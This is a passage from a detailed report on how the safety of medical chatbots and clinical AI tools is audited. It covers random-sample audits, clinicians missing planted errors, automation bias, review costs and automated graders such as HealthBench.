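The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the individual percentages, because the same physician judged all four answers to a question. Only one physician judged each answer, so a strict or lenient rater could shift the percentages for all four chatbots.

Draelos and colleagues also estimate that 43 million US patients ask chatbots medical questions each month, and they apply the 5% rate to that number to get more than 2 million unsafe answers. The sample can't support that figure. The researchers chose questions that ask for advice, because these carry the most risk, and took them from common search-engine queries instead of real chats. They also entered each question alone, so a chatbot couldn't correct itself later in the conversation. The study is a good test of how chatbots handle risky questions, but estimating how often patients get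 unsafe answers would require a random sample of real conversations.

### A random sample of clinic visits in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, used a random sample from everyday care. They studied AI Consult, a tool for clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Patients don't talk to it, so the study's error rates describe clinic visits and can't be applied to a patient chatbot, although the sampling method could be.

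About half of the clinicians had access to the tool. The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits from both groups and had 108 physicians rate the records. The physicians didn't know about the tool or which group a visit came from. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, using reference examples for each score. A 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. About a quarter of the visits received independent ratings from two physicians.

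Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis, so the blinding of the raters is especially important.

The study also shows why flagged cases can mislead. This table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, according to the tool's final signal:

| Final signal | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
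|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Care was worse in visits with red signals, but an auditor who read only those visits would greatly overestimate the overall error rate and miss every error in the green visits, where one in three treatments had a meaningful error.

Penda had done a smaller audit of an earlier version, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Its quality team reviewed 100 random cases. One had too little information to judge, and the team found no unsafe advice in the other 99. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the advice could still have been unsafe. The result made Penda confident enough to continue, which was reasonable because a clinician still made every decision. For a chatbot that advises patients directly, 3% would mean 3,000 unsafe conversations a month in the running example.

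### 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by the New York company Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited a random sample of 20,000 real Ash conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They checked only whether users who mentioned suicide or self-injury received crisis resources, such as the number of the US crisis line. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI.

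A language model read each conversation four times and flagged possible mentions. Ash has a separate classifier that automatically displays crisis information, so psychologists reviewed only the flagged conversations that this classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations the language model flagged | 576 | 224 |
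| Conversations the psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed mentions of suicide or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed mentions without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In September, one positive reading out of four was enough for a flag, but this produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing. In December, the researchers required three, so the fall in flags doesn't mean that fewer users were at risk.

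Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%, but the true rate could be higher because the psychologists didn't read the conversations the model hadn't flagged. The researchers therefore drew another 600 at random from the same 20,000, and clinicians reviewed them without knowing what the software had found. They found no failures, which puts an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.015%, a random sample of 600 would contain no failures about 91% of the time.

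Only six of the 600 conversations mentioned suicide or self-injury. All six users received crisis resources, but with so few cases, the failure rate among users who mention these things could be as high as 39%. The overall bound is much lower mainly because Ash could not fail in this way in the other 99% of conversations. To lower the bound for users at risk to 1%, clinicians would need to review about 300 conversations with such users. Since only about one conversation in 100 is of this kind, a random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to include that many. Stratifying the sample by risk would greatly reduce the reading.

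The three failures also show how much an audit's result depends on its unit and its criterion for passing. In one, the user promised to contact somebody, and Ash didn't give the crisis number until two conversations later. An audit that counted patients instead of conversations might have passed this. In another, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut herself but gave no crisis resources, and she later wrote that the urge had gone away. Under the same criterion, a chatbot that added a hotline number to a harmful reply would pass. Stamatis and colleagues warn against treating hotline text as proof of good care.

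One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in that code, Ash recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources, but the classifier didn't flag the messages. A risk-triggered audit that relied on that classifier would not have selected the conversation.

### What a transcript leaves out

Reviewers can judge an answer only against what the patient wrote. Draelos and colleagues discuss a parent who asks what to do after a child swallows a penny. The child may have swallowed a button battery, which doctors must remove urgently. A reviewer can criticise the chatbot for not asking whether the parent is sure, but can't find out from the transcript what the child swallowed.

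The transcript also doesn't record what the patient does afterwards. A woman advised to go to hospital may leave immediately, wait until morning or decide that the advice is exaggerated. A recorded warning doesn't prove that anybody read it, either. One death in Penda's safety reports was of an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. AI Consult had issued several red alerts, but Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

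To learn what happened to patients, a service has to contact them or check their medical records. Brodeur and colleagues reviewed patients' charts eight weeks after their appointments and found the final diagnosis on AMIE's list in 90% of cases. A clinic can do this for its own patients, but the operator of a public chatbot usually can't, because it may not know who the users are or where they sought care.

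Penda calls patients eight days after a visit, and about 39% of those in the study responded. Among them, 3.8% in the group with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Many patients recover whatever the treatment, so follow-up calls may not reveal a real difference in quality.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of the quality of care. At Penda, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those whose medicines were all appropriate (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest this reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. Likewise, a patient who thanks a chatbot and doesn't return could have received bad advice.

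Complaints can help fill the gap. CHAI recommends tracking how many users report a distressing or harmful experience, with a target of less than 1%. But someone who was falsely reassured may never connect a later illness with the chat, and a patient who dies can't report it. A hospital could ask emergency patients whether they used a chatbot beforehand and, if they agree, send the conversation to the chatbot service for review.

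## Whether clinicians notice errors and agree about them

A midwife who approves a draft and an auditor who reads it a month later both have to see what is wrong with it. They can fail in three ways:

- They miss a real error, which lowers reviewer sensitivity.
- They mark a sound answer as wrong.
- They disagree with each other about an answer because no accepted standard settles the matter.

Training might help a reviewer who overlooks a drug interaction, but it won't settle a question on which doctors disagree. For example, two doctors disagreed about when patients using CataractBot could wash their hair.

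Marking sound conversations as errors causes more trouble when real errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 conversations from the running example, one of which contains a serious error, and wrongly marks 2% of the sound ones. She will mark about 20 sound conversations and at most one with a serious error. If the team counted every mark as an error, it would report an error rate about 20 times too high. A second clinician should confirm each mark before the team counts it as an error.

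### Four planted errors in 18 drafts

In the United States, many patients message their doctors through online portals, and some health systems use AI to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in such drafts to see whether doctors would correct them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, which they could edit before sending them to a fictitious patient.

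Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

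At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Only five caught the error about the child, and one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. Public Citizen wants records of when clinicians intervene, but if edits counted as interventions, these physicians would be recorded as actively reviewing drafts whose errors they missed.

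Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the physicians in this study caught about a quarter to a third of both missing information and false statements. Four errors are too few to show whether reviewers overlook missing information more often, as might be expected.

A different set of errors could also have produced a very different score. The physicians knew that no real patient would be harmed, which may have made them less careful. But more than one in five drafts was wrong, compared with one in 1,000 conversations in the running example. Biro and colleagues suggest that reviewers become less attentive as a tool becomes more reliable, so reviewers in a real service might catch an even smaller share of errors. The 60% sensitivity assumed in the previous section looks optimistic compared with these results.

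### Automation bias in physicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The message study can't show how much automation bias occurred, because no comparison group answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot even without a draft.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases.

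Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three flawed ones, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect could be larger for clinicians who approve drafts, because they have to read every one. But the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap reflects the loss of good help and not the influence of bad advice.

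In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

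When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so the questions with plausible sources may also have been harder. Still, a reviewer who checks a chatbot's draft against the knowledge base could also accept a wrong answer because a source seems to support it. For example, an approved leaflet that recommends ibuprofen for headaches seems to support giving the same advice to a pregnant woman.

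Physicians may copy the AI less in everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted some real consultations. In an analysis of the physicians' notes, those written with PreA's help were barely distinguishable from those written without it, which suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, and the result doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment.

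### Approving drafts and auditing transcripts

The message study most closely resembles approving outputs under time pressure. It simulates a doctor's inbox, where sending a ready-made draft is the quickest way to finish, and Biro and colleagues list workload and burnout among the possible reasons for the missed errors. An auditor might miss fewer errors, having no message to send and reading specifically to find faults.

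Time pressure is a weaker explanation for the results in Pakistan, where the physicians' time limit allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case. An auditor with as much time could also accept a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Misleading sources would be a problem for auditors too, if they see the same sources as the patient or the approving clinician.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases. Their results therefore apply less to clinicians who supervise live conversations than to auditors, who also work from a fixed text.

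More direct evidence on calm review comes from AI scribes, programs that write clinical notes from recorded consultations. *One note in three* (2026) cites a preprint in which clinicians without assistance found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians noticed errors in about a quarter of the flawed notes. But a software vendor produced the preprint, and some of the extra errors may have been false alarms.

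### How reviewers can agree on 95% of chats

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 chats and mark each one safe or unsafe. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Reviewer B: unsafe | Reviewer B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 25 | 940 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 950 chats, or 95%, but 940 of those are chats that neither marked as unsafe. Of the 60 chats that at least one reviewer marked as unsafe, both marked only 10, or 17%.

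Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer marked 3.5% of the chats as unsafe, and the two agreed on 95% of all chats. If they had chosen the unsafe chats at random, they would have agreed on 0.965² + 0.035², or about 93.25%. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9325) / (1 − 0.9325), or about 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low for rare categories even when the reviewers are careful, so an audit report should also include the full table.

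When reviewers score answers on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the reviewers.

Published figures for agreement between clinicians vary widely. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), two internal medicine specialists scored each diagnostic answer on a detailed 19-point scale, without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written it. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.91, which is very high. They also discussed any scores more than two points apart, which would have raised the ICC if the researchers calculated it after those discussions.

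Agreement was weaker in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, where 15 surgeons rated AI-written summaries on five general qualities, such as readability and completeness. Estimated agreement was moderate for most qualities, but the lower confidence limits were between 0.25 and 0.34 for four of the five. These intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) measure the reliability of the surgeons' averaged score, so a single surgeon's rating would be less reliable. The specialists' more detailed scale may explain part of the difference, although the tasks also differed.

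Many studies of chatbot answers can't report agreement at all. Draelos and colleagues, for example, had only one physician rate each answer.

Two reviewers can also agree and be wrong. If both overlook signs of a blood clot, the conversation will be among the 940 in the table that they both called safe.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

To measure sensitivity, the share of errors that reviewers catch, staff can copy conversations that several clinicians have judged sound, put one known error into each copy, and mix the copies into the reviewers' normal work. They should also mix in unchanged conversations from the same set to measure how often reviewers wrongly flag sound answers. The errors should range from obvious to subtle and include missing questions as well as false statements.

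Planting an omission is difficult. Fox and colleagues built a test set of clinical notes by adding, altering or removing single facts. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A chatbot may likewise repeat a warning in several replies, so someone has to check that the planted omission leaves the patient without that warning.

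A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Reducing the uncertainty to about 10 points either way takes about 90 planted errors, so small services may have to pool results from several reviewers or several months.

The score probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors in routine work. Planting even 20 errors among 1,000 conversations would make serious errors about 20 times as common as usual in the running example, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully.

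Planting errors in an audit to test whether clinicians notice them puts nobody at risk, because the conversations are over. If clinicians approve each output before the patient sees it, the software must block a planted draft even when the clinician approves it, and the patient still needs a correct answer without delay.

### Ways to catch more errors

Clinicians can form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, tested an AI dermatology tool with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. The physicians largely resisted wrong advice, but they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first.

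Everett and colleagues found no such advantage to judging first when they randomised 70 clinicians to consult an AI before or after making their own assessment. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two studies' results are compatible because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and the AI was usually good, so following it often helped. A reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors has more reason to judge first.

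In an audit, the software could simply show a reviewer the patient's messages and hide the chatbot's replies until the reviewer has written down how urgent the case is and what the chatbot should ask. Clinicians who approve outputs could do the same for treatment plans, but doing so for every routine message would use up much of the time the chatbot's drafts were meant to save.

Warnings can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of six cases. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on the judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage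 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. It also relied on planted errors, and a mistake that all the models share could be marked green.

The same problem limits the value of a second reviewer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60 of 100 errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 84. But if 30 of the errors are too obscure for either to spot, and their misses on the other 70 are independent, together they catch only about 69. Treating an output as wrong whenever either reviewer flags it also nearly doubles the false alarms.

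Matching cases to specialists should help with errors that take special knowledge to notice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong AI output. But wrong output also sways experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The experiment didn't involve a language model, and almost a third of the suggestions in its main part were wrong.

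The case for checklists is more indirect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial of medical students in which cognitive forcing, a method that makes people pause and question their first impression, did not reduce diagnostic error. A checklist can give more specific instructions, such as to check whether a reply about a headache in pregnancy covers vision and blood pressure. Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers were better at detecting omissions when they first listed the relevant facts and then checked for each one. The same method may help clinicians, but it needs to be tested with them.

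The trials described here didn't vary the number of cases each physician reviewed, so they can't show where to cap workload. A service can look for its own limit by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. If that share falls from 60% to 40% after two hours, shortening shifts would be better than reminding reviewers to concentrate.

### Why imperfect review may still be worthwhile

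Supporters of individual approval can accept all these findings and still want a clinician to read each draft. In the running example, reviewers who caught only a third of the 100 serious errors would stop about 33 a month before they reached patients. An audit of 1,000 random conversations would probably find at most one serious error, after the patient had read the answer.

Review helps in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's mistakes may be harder to spot, because they can read well, while a misheard word often looks odd on the page. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of those who used AI scribes reported correcting nearly all of the notes, though they couldn't report errors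 they had missed.

Supporters also argue that chatbots should be compared with ordinary care. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and, using a very strict standard, found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary of a patient's record higher overall than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. A reviewed chatbot that makes some mistakes could therefore still be safer than the care a patient would otherwise get, especially at night or where doctors are scarce.

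But that comparison doesn't show that the reviewer makes the chatbot safer. Showing that would require comparing the same chatbot with and without review. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI working alone scored at least as well as clinicians who worked with it. As with guardrailed AMIE, the argument for approval then depends on clinicians catching rare, dangerous errors, which the trial was too small to measure.

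Clinician approval can leave patients worse off if developers relax other safeguards because a doctor reads everything. Suppose a looser protocol doubles the serious errors from 100 to 200 a month and reviewers catch a third of them. About 133 would reach patients, compared with 100 under the stricter protocol with no review. A service can guard against this by requiring the chatbot to pass its protocol tests without relying on clinicians to catch errors.

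## What review costs, how much it covers, and what automated graders add

A clinician who needs six minutes to read a conversation gets through ten an hour. If an hour of her time costs $120, each conversation costs $12. Both figures are assumptions. For the 100,000 monthly conversations in the running example, they give these totals:

| Conversations read | Clinician hours | Cost | Serious errors among them |
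|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 10,000 | $1,200,000 | 100 |
| Random 10% (10,000) | 1,000 | $120,000 | About 10 |
| Random 500 | 50 | $6,000 | 0.5 on average |

If a full-time clinician works 150 hours a month, the service would need about 67 of them to read everything and seven to read the 10% sample. The sample would miss about 90 of the 100 serious errors. Reviewers who detect 60% of errors would notice about six of the other 10, but only after patients had read the answers.

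Each serious error costs $12,000 to find whether clinicians read a random tenth of the conversations or all of them, and $20,000 if they notice only 60% of the serious errors in what they read. Estimating the overall error rate costs much less, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many conversations clinicians read and hardly at all on how many the service handles. An audit of 500 conversations is about as informative for a service with a million conversations a month as for one with 100,000.

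The cost of approving consequential outputs depends on what counts as consequential. Suppose 5% of conversations end in a treatment plan or a prescription renewal. Reviewing those 5,000 conversations takes 500 hours and costs $60,000, half the price of the 10% sample. It also lets the clinician stop an error before it reaches the patient. But if advice to stay home also counts, and another 30% of conversations contain it, review takes 3,500 hours and costs $420,000.

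### Published review times and pay

Published review times vary with the task. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, human reviewers took 2.5 minutes per hospital note to answer one question, whether the patient had come from a care home. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI graders in healthcare, cites a study in which physicians took about 10 minutes to rate a summary of a patient's records on nine qualities. At these speeds, reading all 100,000 conversations would take about 4,200 to 16,700 hours and cost $500,000 to $2 million at $120 an hour.

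Approving a treatment plan probably takes longer than reading a conversation. Reviewing a case from guardrailed AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. Assuming such a consultation takes 15 minutes, each review would take nine, and the 5,000 treatment plans and renewals would take 750 hours instead of 500. Vedadi and colleagues report that, on average, the physicians thought 40% of the sections they reviewed needed edits likely to be clinically relevant.

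*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* puts the cost of human review at $0.63 to $0.83 a note, assuming research assistants are paid $15 to $20 an hour. Reading all the conversations in the running example would cost $200,000 at $20 an hour and six minutes per conversation. Research assistants can check whether the chatbot displayed an emergency number, but most couldn't judge whether a blood thinner is still safe for a patient with failing kidneys. A service could save money by giving research assistants the simple checks and clinicians the rest.

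### Two ways to divide 200 hours a month

Suppose the service can pay $24,000 a month for 200 clinician-hours. The chatbot escalates 400 conversations a month, and each takes a clinician 12 minutes, or 80 hours in total. Those patients are waiting for an answer, so both plans below cover every escalated conversation. They differ in how they use the other 120 hours.

| Work | Rules-first plan | Audit-first plan |
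|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Writing and testing protocols | 60 hours | 10 hours |
| Reviewing documents | 35 hours | 10 hours |
| Random audit | 25 hours (250 conversations) | 100 hours (1,000 conversations) |

Under the rules-first plan, clinicians can write and test three new rules every two months, spending 40 hours on each, and keep all 400 documents up to date. But they review very few conversations. If one in 1,000 conversations contains a serious error, their sample would include one about every four months, and reviewers who catch 60% of errors would notice one about every seven months. If a software update made the chatbot ignore a new rule in a small share of conversations, it might be half a year before anyone found out.

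Under the audit-first plan, the clinicians would have a 63% chance each month of reading at least one conversation with a serious error, but they would have time to write only one new rule every four months. Their ten hours for documents would cover about 13 of the 33 yearly reviews due each month, so after a year about 240 of the 400 documents would be overdue. Patients would get more and more outdated answers, and the auditors would judge those answers against the same documents.

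A sensible service would audit more after a launch or a model update, when it knows least about how its chatbot behaves, and move hours to protocols and documents once the audits have revealed the common faults. Reading conversations at random is an inefficient way to find individual errors, so some of the audit hours could go to conversations that software has flagged.

### Three large clinician efforts

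Some developers have recruited far more clinicians than this hypothetical service could afford. Those clinicians mostly worked on training data and tests, so we can learn little from their work about how many live conversations clinicians can supervise.

In Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026), 160 paid physicians from 14 specialties spent two months checking training material for SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical language model. They started with 362,130 candidate items, each a multiple-choice exam question with its answer and a written explanation, and kept 311,088. Another model tried to answer each question up to five times, and the 6.4% it never got right went to an expert panel.

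At least two clinicians approved every item kept in the dataset, an average of more than 3,800 approvals per physician. Even if the physicians had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, they would have had only about five minutes for each approval. These totals are approximate because the paper also gives a second figure for the dataset's size, 320,710 items.

A group of 160 physicians might not be able to keep up with 100,000 conversations a month, although this seems to suggest they could. Exam questions are easier to review because they have agreed answers and the reviewer doesn't have to work out what a worried patient left unsaid. Nearly half of the physicians were also in their first or second year of residency. A service would have to repeat the effort every month.

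**Hippocratic AI** is a US company whose voice chatbot phones patients, for example to follow up after a hospital stay. Bhimani (2025), the company's co-founder and chief medical officer, reports in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that 6,234 clinicians, 5,969 of them nurses, evaluated 307,038 calls, or about 49 each. Hippocratic AI says these were test calls that it hired the clinicians to make. Nurses employed by the company reviewed any errors the clinicians flagged and passed difficult cases to physicians.

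According to Bhimani, the share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the third major release. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then to 0.07%. Advice that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%, so higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous errors.

The programme has since grown to more than 7,700 clinicians and 775,000 test calls, according to Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*. The company's *Built For Trust* reports 725,000 test calls and over 200 million live patient interactions, or one test call for about every 276 interactions.

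In its paper *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company claims a "clinical safety score" of 99.9% across more than 10 million live calls. If that score is the share of safe calls, the remaining 0.1% would be about 10,000 calls.

**OpenAI's** network has more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs by January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a total of over 700,000 by June. These figures are also company claims, and the increase of about 100,000 in 23 weeks works out at two or three outputs a day per physician.

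The physicians review example responses and describe what a good one would contain, and OpenAI uses their feedback to train and test its models. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so everything the network has ever reviewed is less than 0.1% of one week's messages. OpenAI relies on automated monitors for live traffic.

Before releasing a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, OpenAI also had physician advisers try it in their daily work. They rated 99.6% of responses across 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. If the remaining 0.4% applied to whole conversations, it would amount to 400 conversations a month in the running example. Physicians also ask clearer questions than most patients and are better able to notice a bad answer.

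### How an automated grader works

A service can set up an automated grader in five steps:

1. **Clinicians write the criteria.** Each should have a yes-or-no answer, such as "Does the chatbot ask a pregnant patient with a headache about her vision?" Broad scales often fail to separate good answers from bad ones. In SafeMed-R1's data, physicians gave 94.6% of items the middle score for completeness.
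2. **The model scores the conversations.** It receives a full conversation with the criteria, marks each criterion as met or not met, and quotes the words it relied on.
3. **Clinicians check a random subset.** They mark the same criteria without seeing the model's marks, so that these can't influence them.
4. **The team examines each disagreement.** The model may have misread the conversation, the clinician may have missed something, or the criterion may be too vague for anybody to apply consistently.
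5. **The team revises the criteria and tests them on new conversations.** Results on the old ones would look too good, because the team has just adjusted the criteria to fit them.

*TAF-MED* (2026), a safety test of chatbots whose users say they intend to treat themselves, followed part of this pattern. An automated grader labelled 12,000 responses, and physicians independently checked 400 of the conversations and settled their disagreements with each other.

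Automated graders cost far less than clinicians. In the care-home study, a language model classified each note in about five seconds for $0.03. At that price, grading all 100,000 conversations would cost $3,000 a month. Grading long conversations against many criteria would cost more, but even ten times the price would come to $30,000, compared with $1.2 million for clinicians.

The larger expense is often the time clinicians spend reading false alarms. Suppose a grader catches 80 of the 100 serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound conversations. It would flag about 5,075 conversations, which would take more than 500 hours to read. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, clinicians would have about 1,080 to read, which would take 108 hours. The audit-first plan spends a similar amount of time on audits, 100 hours, but the conversations read would contain one serious error instead of 80.

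### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of how well language models answer health questions, is the best-known example of automated grading with clinicians' criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model wrote most of the conversations.

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer gains seven points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses eight if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. A grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets:

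score = points for the criteria met / highest possible number of points

An answer can score well and still miss a serious risk. Suppose the woman who is 24 weeks pregnant and has a headache asks about ibuprofen, and a grader uses an invented set of criteria. An answer earns eight points for telling her to avoid ibuprofen, three for suggesting paracetamol, two for plain language and seven for asking about her vision and blood pressure. An answer that meets every criterion except the last scores 13 out of 20, or 65%, even though she may have pre-eclampsia. A service that grades live conversations should therefore automatically fail answers that miss certain criteria, whatever their total score.

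*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 2,500 cases, deals with part of this problem. It gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria for the case, and it uses two graders instead of one. An answer could still meet 10 criteria and miss the most important one.

To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, Agnoli and colleagues drew 3,000 examples that physicians had already marked. They measured agreement using the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and reaches 1 when two raters always agree. Random guessing scores about 0.5 at best. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

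The grader therefore matched physicians about as well as they matched each other, but that is a modest standard, because physicians often disagreed. The result is also an average over all the criteria, so it doesn't show how often the grader misses something like the double dose of warfarin.

Agnoli and colleagues then used the grader on the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. None of their coders had clinical training, and applying the 41,180 criteria at one minute each would have taken a person nearly 700 hours. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, and scored much higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%). Where the physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

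### Agreement between graders and clinicians

Graders do best on narrow questions with a definite answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used them to extract diagnoses from text and to find where a given diagnosis stood in a list. When a clinician checked their work, each grader had found at least 96% of the relevant items, and no more than 5% of its findings were wrong. The study in *Artificial Authority* used a grader to rate summaries of patients' records. The grader took 22 seconds per summary, and its ratings agreed strongly with the physicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.82).

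The evidence that automated graders can detect missing information in answers to patients is much weaker, and missing information is often what makes an answer dangerous. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as graders, with three kinds of criteria, on two datasets. The first, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about young adults' mental health and care in pregnancy. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how harmful the omission was, and 34% of the answers were incomplete. The second dataset has 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

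The researchers measured how often a grader scored a complete answer above an incomplete one in a random pair, where guessing would be right half the time. The graders were right in 49% to 56% of comparisons on MedExpert and 50% to 66% on HealthBench. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, no fewer than if they had picked answers at random.

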